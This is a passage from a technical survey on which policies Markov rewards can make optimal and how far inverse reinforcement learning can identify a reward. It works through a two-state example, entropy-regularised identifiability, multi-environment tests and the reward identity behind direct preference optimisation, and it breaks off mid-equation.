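In the two-state environment, a policy has four visit counts, one for each state and action, but they are all determined by two numbers. Let x be the expected discounted number of times the agent leaves state 0, and y the number of times it leaves state 1. The agent starts in state 0 half the time. Each time it stays in state 0 or leaves state 1, it is in state 0 at the next step, which counts half as much. Its visits to state 0 therefore equal 0.5 + 0.5 × (visits to state 0 − x + y), which gives 1 + y − x. Its visits to state 1 are 1 + x − y.

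| Policy | x (leaves state 0) | y (leaves state 1) | Visits to state 0 | Visits to state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| go to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| go to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| swap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a graph of x against y, the four policies are the corners of a kite, with "stay" and "swap" at opposite ends of its long diagonal. Each edge joins two policies that differ in one state, and policies that randomise only in that state lie along it. Full-support policies lie inside the kite.

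A reward on states and actions consists of four numbers here, and it can change in two independent ways without affecting how it ranks policies. The first is adding a constant to every reward. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Along a run these additions cancel, apart from −Φ(starting state), which the agent does not control. The quantity px² played the same role in the calculation for the one-variable plant. With Φ equal to 0 in state 0 and −2 in state 1, shaping turns the zero reward into the trivial reward from earlier, in which state 1 adds 2 and action 1 subtracts 1.

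Shaping and adding a constant can reduce any reward to one that is zero for staying, a for leaving state 0 and b for leaving state 1. A policy's value is then ax + by, so policies of equal value lie on parallel straight lines. The best policies are those that such a line touches last as it slides across the kite in the direction of increasing value. They form either a single corner or a whole edge. Any corner can be the only point touched last if the line has the right slope, so each of the four policies is uniquely optimal for some reward. The action-matching reward for "swap" gives each policy the value x + y − 2, which is highest at the far end of the kite.

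A policy inside the kite can be optimal only if a and b are both 0. For example, the policy that tosses a fair coin in both states lies at (0.5, 0.5), and small changes to its two probabilities can move it in any direction on the graph. If a or b is nonzero, one of those directions increases its value. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for finite MDPs in which every state is reachable. Visit counts vary in |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If a policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, small changes to it can move its counts in all of these dimensions. Value is a linear function of the counts, so it can have its maximum at such a policy only if it is constant.

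### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's value is a weighted sum of the last two columns of the table. "Stay" and "swap" both have visits of (1, 1), midway between the (1.5, 0.5) of "go to 0" and the (0.5, 1.5) of "go to 1", so their value is the average of the other two policies' values. An average equals the larger of two numbers only when the numbers are equal, so "stay" and "swap" are optimal only when the reward is the same in both states. Ng and Russell's condition also implies this for "stay".

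Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studied this restriction in detail. He counts visits from a single starting state and calls a policy's visits non-dominated if some state-only reward, at some discount factor, makes them strictly better than every alternative from that state. From state 0, "swap" has visits of (4/3, 2/3). This is one third of (2, 0), the visits from staying in state 0, plus two thirds of (1, 1), the visits from moving to state 1 and staying there. Turner proves that a mixture of other available visit counts, such as this one, is always dominated, and that it is optimal only when every part of the mixture is also optimal. In a similar example in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, alternating between two states is never uniquely optimal if the agent could stay in either.

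"Stay" fails for a different reason. Its visits are (2, 0) from state 0 and (0, 2) from state 1. Each is non-dominated because it is uniquely best when the starting state has the higher reward, but no single reward function makes both uniquely best.

To deal with such conflicts, Turner considers the set of all deterministic policies that are best from every state under a given reward, which he calls an optimal policy set. He proves that a set of policies is an optimal policy set for some state-only reward if and only if one can assign numbers to the states so that the set contains exactly the greedy policies. A greedy policy always takes an action that maximizes the expected number of the next state.

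In one direction of the proof, the numbers are the values that the best policy achieves from each state. The other direction starts with the numbers v and a greedy policy π, and sets the reward in each state s to v(s) minus γ times the expected v of the next state under π. This makes v(s) the value of π from state s. For "go to 1", let v be 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. At γ = 0.5, the rewards are −0.5 in state 0 and 0.5 in state 1. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and starting in state 0 is worth −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0, which matches v. At γ = 0.9, the rewards are −0.9 and 0.1.

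The construction works at every discount factor, so the same optimal policy sets are available at each one, and making the agent more patient does not change the negative result for "stay".

Turner's theorem also turns the problem into a test much like Afriat's. In each state the policy picks one of several lotteries over next states, and the test is whether a single set of numbers ranks every chosen lottery above its alternatives. The "stay" policy picks state 0 over state 1 when it is in state 0, and the reverse when it is in state 1. No set of numbers fits both choices, just as no utility function fitted the shopper's two purchases.

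How much behaviour this test excludes depends on the environment. Suppose an agent can move from any of ten states to any other, or stay where it is, in one step. There are ten billion deterministic policies, but a state-only reward can make only ten of them uniquely optimal, namely those that always go to the same state. In a game tree, there is only one way to reach each position, so the position identifies the action that led to it. A state-only reward can therefore reward each action through the position it leads to, and so can make any deterministic policy optimal.

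As with "linger", a modeller can create such a record by redefining the state. If the state in the two-state environment includes the agent's previous position, a state-only reward can be 1 whenever the agent has not moved. "Stay" then has a value of 1, "go to 0" and "go to 1" each have a value of 0.75, and "swap" has a value of 0.

### More than one acceptable policy

Rewards on states and actions also can't always make several chosen policies optimal and no others. Suppose the designer wants the agent to take the same action in every state but doesn't mind which one. Then only "go to 0" and "go to 1" should be optimal. But if both are optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, so "stay" and "swap" are optimal too. On the graph, "go to 0" and "go to 1" are opposite corners of the kite, and a line through both cuts across the middle.

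Turner proves that, for state-only rewards, optimal policies remain optimal if they exchange actions in some of the states. He calls this property mixing and matching, and the argument also works when rewards depend on actions. If every policy reaches every state, the optimal policies are exactly those that choose from a list of permitted actions in each state. Conversely, for any such lists, a reward that penalises all other actions makes exactly those policies optimal. The two-state environment has three possible lists per state, so 9 of its 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some reward. With four states and three actions, 2,401 of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets can.

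Abel and colleagues studied such failures systematically. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it through a Markov reward to a learning agent, Bob. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable deterministic policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is strictly worse;
- a partial ordering of the deterministic policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
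- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can express a preference for reaching a goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

For each kind of task, they prove that there is an example, in some environment, that no Markov reward can express. One example with two states and two actions covers all three kinds. Its acceptable policies take each action in exactly one state, which resembles the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR), and the mixing argument shows that no Markov reward can express this task.

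The proof for trajectories is even shorter. The agent acts once in the first state and once in the second. The task is to use a different action in each, so the good trajectories are 1-then-2 and 2-then-1, and the bad ones are 1-then-1 and 2-then-2. Together, the two good trajectories contain the same actions in the same states at the same steps as the two bad ones. The returns of the good pair therefore add up to the same total as those of the bad pair, so the good trajectories cannot both have higher returns than the bad ones. Abel and colleagues add that Alice still cannot express the XOR task for policies even if she can also choose the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

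They also consider a weaker requirement, under which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable policy. In the two-state environment, suppose every policy except "swap" is acceptable. A penalty of 1 for leaving either state gives "stay" a value of 0, "go to 0" and "go to 1" −0.5 each, and "swap" −2, so this reward meets the weaker requirement. No reward here can make exactly three policies tie for first place. The table gives the number of sets, out of 15, that each kind of reward can express.

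| Reward may depend on | Acceptable policies tie for first | Acceptable policies only have to beat the rest |
|---|---|---|
| state only | 3 | 5 |
| state and action | 9 | 13 |

The pairs of opposite corners, "stay" with "swap" and "go to 0" with "go to 1", are the two sets that no reward on states and actions can express in either sense. Utility functions on whole histories can express only the first pair, by assigning 1 to every history in which the agent either always stays or always moves. Of the four policies, only "stay" and "swap" are certain to get the 1.

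No utility function works for the other pair, "go to 0" and "go to 1". "Stay" acts exactly like "go to 0" when it starts in state 0, and exactly like "go to 1" when it starts in state 1. If those two policies are optimal, each does as well as possible from either start, so "stay" does too. "Stay" is unacceptable because its action depends on the state, but the agent never changes state under this policy, so no single run shows the dependence.

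*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an XOR task in which the agent visits both states in turn whatever it does, so each run reveals the policy. Markov rewards still cannot express the task. Reward machines, which give the reward a small memory, can, and so can Markov rewards combined with a suitable nonlinear function. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "the agent eventually reaches state A", can also express it. But it only sorts runs by whether they satisfy the condition, so in a deterministic environment it cannot give three deterministic policies three different ranks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions another solution, published in 2022, that constructs a larger state.

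A designer can also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of Markov rewards characterises that set. Action-matching rewards suggest why. For each unacceptable policy, the designer defines a reward that gives 1 for every action the policy would not take, then accepts only policies with a positive value on every reward. If only "go to 0" and "go to 1" are acceptable, one reward gives 1 for leaving a state and the other gives 1 for staying. "Stay" has zero value on the first reward and "swap" has zero value on the second, while the two acceptable policies have positive value on both.

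### Finding the reward or ruling it out

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It computes the visit counts of the acceptable and fringe policies, then uses a linear programme to look for a bounded reward under which the acceptable policies have equal values and every fringe policy falls short by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. The reward expresses the task if the largest ε is positive, and no reward does if it is zero. Without the margin ε, the zero reward would satisfy every constraint, as it did in inverse reinforcement learning.

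Checking the fringe is enough because changing the action in one state at a time can always improve a policy that is not optimal. If the best policy were unacceptable, a series of such improvements would lead to it from an acceptable policy and would have to cross the fringe. The constraints rule this out because they make every fringe policy worse than every acceptable one.

Suppose only "stay" is acceptable. The fringe is "go to 0" and "go to 1", and a penalty for leaving either state puts both below "stay". The algorithm doesn't need to check "swap". Now suppose "go to 0" and "go to 1" are both acceptable and have value v. The fringe is "stay" and "swap", whose values can be at most v − ε. The equation relating the four values requires

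2v = 1.5 × J(stay) + 0.5 × J(swap) ≤ 2v − 2ε,

so ε cannot be positive and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, which includes the list of policies. An environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, so this list can be very long. The method also requires that rewards can take any value. If they must come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm is known and probably none exists. Turner says he conjectured in 2020 that one could efficiently decide which policy sets are optimal for some reward, and credits Abel and colleagues with proving a more general result.

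Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each experimental setting and running the algorithm on them. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and randomly chosen transitions. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the weaker requirement, and fewer were when the acceptable policies were less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

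The effect of dissimilarity, at least, follows because combining two optimal policies' actions state by state produces another optimal policy. If every policy reaches every state, two policies must therefore differ in exactly one state to be the only optimal ones. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, and each differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state, so a random pair meets this condition 10% of the time.

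In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used the grid world with a goal and a fire, in which 35% of moves slip sideways. They chose two acceptable policies that are extremely cautious near the fire, where the agent moves in a safe direction and relies on slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, quickly learned one of these policies from the reward their method produced. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

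Abel and colleagues attribute the fast learning to how much knowledge the set of acceptable policies contains. The experiment confirms that the computed reward works, but the designer has to specify the behaviour before computing the reward, as with Dewey's utility function.

### Which orderings a reward can produce

In six of the 12 strict orderings that rewards can produce in the two-state environment, "go to 0" ranks below "go to 1". (Skalse and colleagues' list has seven lines because it repeats one.) The table gives a reward for each of the six, with zero reward for staying.

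| Pay for leaving state 0 | Pay for leaving state 1 | Ordering from worst to best | Values in that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | stay, go to 0, go to 1, swap | 0, 0.5, 1, 3 |
| 4 | −1 | go to 0, stay, go to 1, swap | −0.5, 0, 2, 3 |
| 4 | −3 | go to 0, stay, swap, go to 1 | −1.5, 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | −4 | go to 0, swap, stay, go to 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1.5 |
| 1 | −4 | swap, go to 0, stay, go to 1 | −3, −2, 0, 0.5 |
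| −1 | −2 | swap, go to 0, go to 1, stay | −3, −1, −0.5, 0 |

Each row swaps two adjacent policies from the row above. Moving down the table corresponds to rotating the direction in which value increases on the graph. Two policies swap places when that direction is perpendicular to the line joining them, which happens once per half turn. The four policies form six pairs, and no two of the joining lines are parallel, so a half turn produces six orderings. The other half turn produces the reverse of each.

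The policies in neighbouring rows tie in a direction between those rows. For example, if the reward is 4 for leaving state 0 and 0 for leaving state 1, "stay" and "go to 0" tie for last place. Skalse and colleagues found by computer that no reward makes exactly three policies tie. State-only rewards allow only the direction between the third and fourth rows, where "stay" and "swap" tie, and its opposite. Rewards that can also depend on the action allow all the other directions.

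The same geometry limits how far two rewards can agree when random policies are included. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two non-trivial rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, though one may have a tie where the other has a strict preference, then they rank all policies identically. If the rewards' directions differed, their lines of equal value through a point inside the kite would cross there, and some nearby random policy would be better than the policy at that point under one reward and worse under the other.

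## Random policies and several environments, from 2002

Under the ordinary definition of optimality, a policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal only for a trivial reward. Yet observed behaviour often looks like this, as when taxi drivers vary their routes. Economists and computer scientists have therefore built models in which optimal behaviour looks random. These models change which policies are optimal for some reward and how many rewards make each policy optimal.

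### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies can match an imperfect demonstrator's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to choose one over another. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the most random probability distribution over paths that matches those expectations. It measures randomness by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all the probabilities p are equal. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal total reward are equally likely.

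They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each trip had its own destination and so its own MDP, but they assumed the same reward weights for every trip. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance drivers covered, compared with 75.3% for Ratliff and colleagues' maximum margin method and 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. This is some evidence about what drivers prefer, because the reward had only 22 features and was tested on trips that weren't used to fit its weights.

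Later work puts entropy into the agent's own objective. At each step the agent receives its reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, where λ > 0. The value of a policy π is the expected total of

γᵗ[R(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)].

With a constant reward, only the entropy bonus can vary between policies. If every state has the same number of actions, the bonus is highest when the agent chooses uniformly at random, so the uniform policy is the only optimal one. In the two-state environment, this means tossing a fair coin at every step. A zero reward therefore no longer explains "swap" or any other non-uniform policy.

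If the number of actions varies, an indifferent agent need not choose uniformly. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, where the first choice is between route 3 and a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. Their model gives each route a probability of 1/3, while a driver who chose uniformly at each junction would take route 3 half the time. Under the discounted objective with γ = 0.5, the agent takes route 3 about 41% of the time. This is less than half because the other road offers a second choice and so a second entropy bonus.

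Like Ramachandran and Amir's evidence against a constant reward, this result depends on how an indifferent agent behaves. Suppose that, instead of receiving an entropy bonus, the agent is penalized for departing from some default policy, as in many training methods for language models. A zero reward then makes the default uniquely optimal, so an analyst who can choose the default can explain any policy with a zero reward.

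### A reward for every full-support policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given full-support policy π optimal under the entropy-regularised objective. Let V(s) be the highest value the agent can get from state s. Taking action a there is worth Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. The best compromise between this quantity and the entropy bonus is to choose actions with probability

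π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Any reward that makes π optimal must therefore have this form. Conversely, replacing V with any function v of the states gives a reward for which π is uniquely optimal and has value v.

Cao and colleagues prove the converse with an inequality about averages. In a shorter proof, the terms in v cancel over a whole run, as in potential shaping, leaving only v(starting state). If the agent follows some policy μ, each step also adds λ[log π(a|s) − log μ(a|s)]. Its average under μ is never positive, and is zero only if μ and π give the same probabilities in state s. A policy therefore loses value wherever it differs from π.

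As a check, suppose the policy swaps states with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. With v = 0, the formula gives a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 for swapping and log 0.2 = −1.61 for staying. Adding 1.61 to every reward doesn't change behaviour, so these rewards are equivalent to log 4 = 1.39 for swapping and 0 for staying. Both states have the same rewards, so the future is worth the same from either and only the immediate reward affects the choice. The odds of swapping are therefore exp(1.39) = 4 to 1, which is the original probability of 0.8.

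Other choices of v produce rewards that look quite different but make the same policy optimal.

| v(0), v(1) | Stay in 0 | Leave 0 | Stay in 1 | Leave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.22, 3.22 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 3.22, 5.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| 3.22, 1.83 | 0 | 2.08 | −0.69 | 0 |

The first row is close to an action-matching reward, since it gives a higher reward for the action the policy takes more often. In the second row, both actions in state 0 give zero reward, and the agent usually leaves because rewards are higher in state 1.

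The formula does not work for deterministic policies, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. With λ = 1, for the optimal policy to leave with probability 0.999, the reward for leaving must exceed the reward for staying by 6.9. For a probability of 0.999999, the difference must be 13.8. "Swap" would require an infinite penalty for staying. With the entropy bonus, full-support policies can be uniquely optimal and deterministic policies cannot, which is the reverse of the ordinary case. The required difference in rewards is proportional to λ, so the ordinary case returns as λ approaches zero.

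### How many rewards fit one policy

A full-support policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. A reward on states and actions has |S||A| numbers. The difference is |S|, because v has one value for each state and each can be chosen independently. In the two-state environment, fixing the policy leaves two of the reward's four numbers free.

These remaining degrees of freedom are potential shaping, with v = −Φ. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which v is the same in all states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies of every ordinary MDP unchanged. As Cao and colleagues point out, two rewards in an ordinary MDP can share an optimal policy without differing only by shaping. The deterministic policy "go to 1", for instance, was optimal for a half-plane of rewards on states. With the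 entropy bonus, shaping is the only source of ambiguity, so the rewards that fit π are λ log π plus any shaping term.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In these spaces, the reward can also change freely on any set of states and actions that the agent has zero probability of reaching. For example, if the states form a continuous line, changing the reward at a single point may have no effect on behaviour.

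An observer can also infer from the random choices how strong a preference is. Suppose the agent goes to state 1 with probability 0.8 from either state. The only state-only reward that explains this, up to a constant, is 2.77 for being in state 1, whereas the deterministic policy shows only that state 1 is at least as good as state 0. The value 2.77 is for λ = 1. Doubling both λ and the reward would not change the agent's behavior, so the observer has to know λ or choose it by convention.

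State-only rewards still exclude many policies. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for such a reward to exist. In the two-state environment, it requires the probability of action 1 to be the same in both states, so the policy that swaps with probability 0.8 has no state-only reward. Similarly, "swap" has no non-trivial state-only reward.

In a numerical test, Cao and colleagues generated a random reward for an environment with ten states and five actions and computed the optimal policy. The policy fixes 40 of the reward's 50 numbers. They then ran six searches for the reward, each from a random starting point. The searches reproduced the policy almost exactly but did not recover the true reward. More data on the same behaviour would not have helped, because the searches already used the exact policy and transition probabilities.

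### Choices that only look random

Economists had a similar result earlier, for people who do not randomise. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among several alternatives, as in decisions about retirement or education. The utility of each alternative has a part that depends on observable circumstances and a random part that only the person knows. The person always picks the best alternative, but the choices look random to the economist. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a common assumption, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in the entropy-regularised problem.

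Magnac and Thesmar credit Rust's *Structural estimation of markov decision processes* (1994) with showing that data on choices generally don't determine such models. They show that the economist has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden parts, and the present and future utilities of one reference alternative. Exactly one set of utilities for the other alternatives then fits the data. Fixing these things differently gives other utilities that fit equally well.

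*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the shaping theorem to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. The choice of reference explains two rows of the table above. If the reward for staying is always zero, the agent appears to like leaving both states. If the reward for action 0 is always zero, the agent appears to like action 1 in state 0 and dislike it in state 1.

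Choices do not reveal whether a person cares about the future. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's 1993 finding that any model of a forward-looking person has an equivalent model in which the person considers only the present. Setting γ and v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives R = λ log π, a reward that fits π whenever π has full support. They observe that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly make this assumption.

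One remedy is to assume that some alternative has the same current value in two situations. If people choose differently in those situations, the difference must come from their future prospects, and its size usually determines the discount factor. An economist who makes several such assumptions may find that the data contradict them, but, as with non-satiation, has to justify them on other grounds.

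### One reward for two environments

Requiring the reward to explain behaviour in more than one environment can also narrow it down. Suppose a second two-state environment swaps the two actions' destinations, so that action a leads to state 1 − a. The discount factor and λ stay the same, and a single reward R(s,a) must explain a full-support policy in each environment.

The log-odds of action 1 are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of action 0. Let V be the values in the first environment and W those in the second. By the formula for the optimal policy, the log-odds in state s are

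- first environment: [R(s,1) − R(s,0) + γ(V(1) − V(0))]/λ
- second environment: [R(s,1) − R(s,0) − γ(W(1) − W(0))]/λ

Subtracting one from the other removes the rewards and leaves an expression that contains only V and W and does not depend on s. A common reward therefore exists only if the log-odds differ between the environments by the same amount in both states. This condition is also sufficient. When it holds, one can solve for V and W, and the common reward is unique up to a constant.

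The table applies the test to three agents. In both environments, each agent does what the first column describes with probability 0.8. Each pair of numbers is for state 0 and state 1, in that order, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5.

| Usual behaviour | Log-odds, first environment | Log-odds, second environment | Difference | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to state 1 | 1.39, 1.39 | −1.39, −1.39 | 2.77, 2.77 | 2.77 in state 1 |
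| take action 1 | 1.39, 1.39 | 1.39, 1.39 | 0, 0 | 1.39 for action 1 |
| move to the other state | 1.39, −1.39 | −1.39, 1.39 | 2.77, −2.77 | none |

The first two agents behave identically in the first environment. Observing them in the second environment distinguishes them and determines each agent's reward. The third agent fails the test even though "keep moving" is a simple goal. A reward on states and actions can encourage movement only by assigning higher reward to particular actions, and the actions that move the agent in one environment leave it in place in the other.

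Most pairs of policies have no common reward. A pair has four free numbers here, while the reward has only three that matter, because adding a constant has no effect. A pair whose four action probabilities are drawn independently from a continuous range has a common reward with probability zero. With ten states, five actions and sufficiently different environments, a pair of policies has 80 free numbers and the reward has 49 that matter.

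Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine their common reward up to a constant, if one exists, provided that the environments are "value-distinguishing". Roughly, this means that no shaping term can be the same in both environments unless it is constant. The condition is hard to check in that form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, they write the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, then stack the results. Here T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for a in the two environments. The policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stacked matrix (the number of independent rows) is 2|S| − 1. The two environments above give a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3, so they meet the condition.

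### Changing the discount factor

A single environment may be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the observer sees the agent act with two different discount factors. The first two rewards in the earlier table produce the same policy at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, when the agent ignores future rewards, it leaves each state with probability 0.8 under the first reward, but under the second it leaves state 0 with probability 0.5 and state 1 with probability 0.94. Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this case too, and the two-state environment satisfies it. When Cao and colleagues repeated their numerical test with policies for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

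An agent with a fixed deadline provides this kind of variation by itself, because only the immediate reward matters on its last step, while future rewards also matter on earlier steps. Cao and colleagues show that the agent's policy until the deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the agent's actions can lead it through sufficiently varied sequences of states. They assume that the observer knows the reward for the final state.

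All the ambiguity returns if the reward may change from step to step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for this case. For any time-varying policy with full support, each choice of values at each step gives a reward that makes the policy optimal. The paper proposes choosing among these rewards by favouring sparse or low-rank ones, which again assumes something about what rewards are like.

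### Rewards that depend on the next state

The third agent in the two-environment test usually moves to the other state. If the reward can depend on the next state, a reward of 1.39 for every step that ends in a different state explains this behaviour in both environments. Within one environment, averaging over next states would turn this into a reward that depends only on the state and action, but the averages differ between the two environments.

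A reward on the state, the action and the next state can fit any pair of full-support policies in this example. Let R₁(s,a) be any reward that fits the first policy and R₂(s,a) any reward that fits the second. Action a leads to state a in the first environment and to state 1 − a in the second, so the action and next state together identify the environment. The combined reward is R₁(s,a) if the next state is a, and R₂(s,a) otherwise. Each policy is then uniquely optimal in its own environment, so the test no longer excludes any such pair.

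The environments need not be deterministic or completely different. Suppose an action leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, and that its average reward has to be r₁ in the first and r₂ in the second. A reward of 3r₁ − 2r₂ when the next state is 1 and 3r₂ − 2r₁ when it is 0 gives both averages. Two equations of this kind have a solution whenever the action's transition probabilities differ between the environments. If the probabilities are almost the same, the solution may require very large rewards, so limiting the size of the reward would let the test rule out some policies again.

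With more environments, some combinations of policies also fit no reward of this kind. With two states and two actions, such a reward has eight numbers. Potential shaping accounts for two of them, and it leaves the policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. The policies in four environments have eight free numbers in total, so the other six reward numbers cannot fit every combination of policies. Adding more environments never determines the two shaping numbers unless the discount factor also changes.

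### Choosing environments, and what remains unknown

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. Their agent is optimal in the ordinary sense, and its reward depends only on the state. Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the observer wants to know the value z of a third state. In one environment, the agent can either stay in the third state forever or enter a lottery that puts it in the best state forever with probability p and otherwise in the worst. Its choice shows whether z is above or below p. Each environment can halve the remaining range, so ten can narrow it to about one thousandth.

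Amin and Singh prove that when an observer has enough control over the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of reward values and ε is the permitted error. They also give a method for observers who can choose only from certain environments. In a simple maze, this method did much better than inferring the reward from one environment. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), studies how to infer rewards that carry over to new tasks.

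The choice of environment can greatly affect how much an observer learns about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that have the same reward features in different layouts. Demonstrations in the first grid leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations in the second. A reward learned in the first grid therefore works in both, while one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

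Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many environments are used. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. A bonus for rain adds the same expected amount to the value of every policy, so it never affects behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward, even up to a constant. The missing information would matter if an agent with the inferred reward later gained some control over the weather.

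Rolland and colleagues therefore also study a more modest aim. They give a condition under which a reward that fits two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even if it is not the experts' true reward, and they show that a reward built from a small set of features is easier to determine. Both approaches still need accurate transition probabilities, because a small error in these can change the rank of the matrix the test depends on.

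*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly sets a weaker goal for environments with several agents. One fixed pair of policies may not determine a player's exact reward, so the method looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect demonstrators instead of several environments. Each demonstrator comes with a stated limit on how far its behaviour falls short of optimal, which rules out some rewards. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that satisfy all the limits, and Kim and colleagues determine exactly when it shrinks the set. But the limits never exclude the zero reward, under which every demonstrator's shortfall is zero, so Kim and colleagues add strategies for choosing among the rewards that remain.

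## Language models and their implicit rewards, 2023 to 2026

A language model gives a nonzero probability to every possible continuation of a text, so it is a full-support policy. Every such policy is uniquely optimal for some reward if the objective includes a bonus for randomness or a penalty for deviating from a default policy. In 2023 this fact became the basis of a training method. Researchers have since tested whether the rewards derived from language models this way are useful.

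### The identity behind direct preference optimisation

Developers often fit a language model to human preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x. They then train the language model π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

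The reference model π_ref is usually the language model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β > 0 sets how heavily it is penalized. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

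Now take any model μ that gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference, and define the reward

r(x, y) = β log(μ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + f(x),

where f(x) is any function of the prompt. When a model π is trained on this reward, the reference probabilities in the reward and in the penalty cancel. For each prompt, the objective becomes

f(x) − β × KL(π ‖ μ).

This is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π gives the same probabilities as μ. The arbitrary model μ is therefore uniquely optimal. The term f(x) adds the same amount to every answer, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

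Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, go in the other direction. They start with a reward r and use the known solution to the training problem,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Every reward that makes π_r optimal therefore has the form above. For a given model, reference and β, these rewards differ only in the term that depends on the prompt.

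Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers, which is not feasible. But a common model of human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only differences between rewards. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore adjust the language model itself until

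β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

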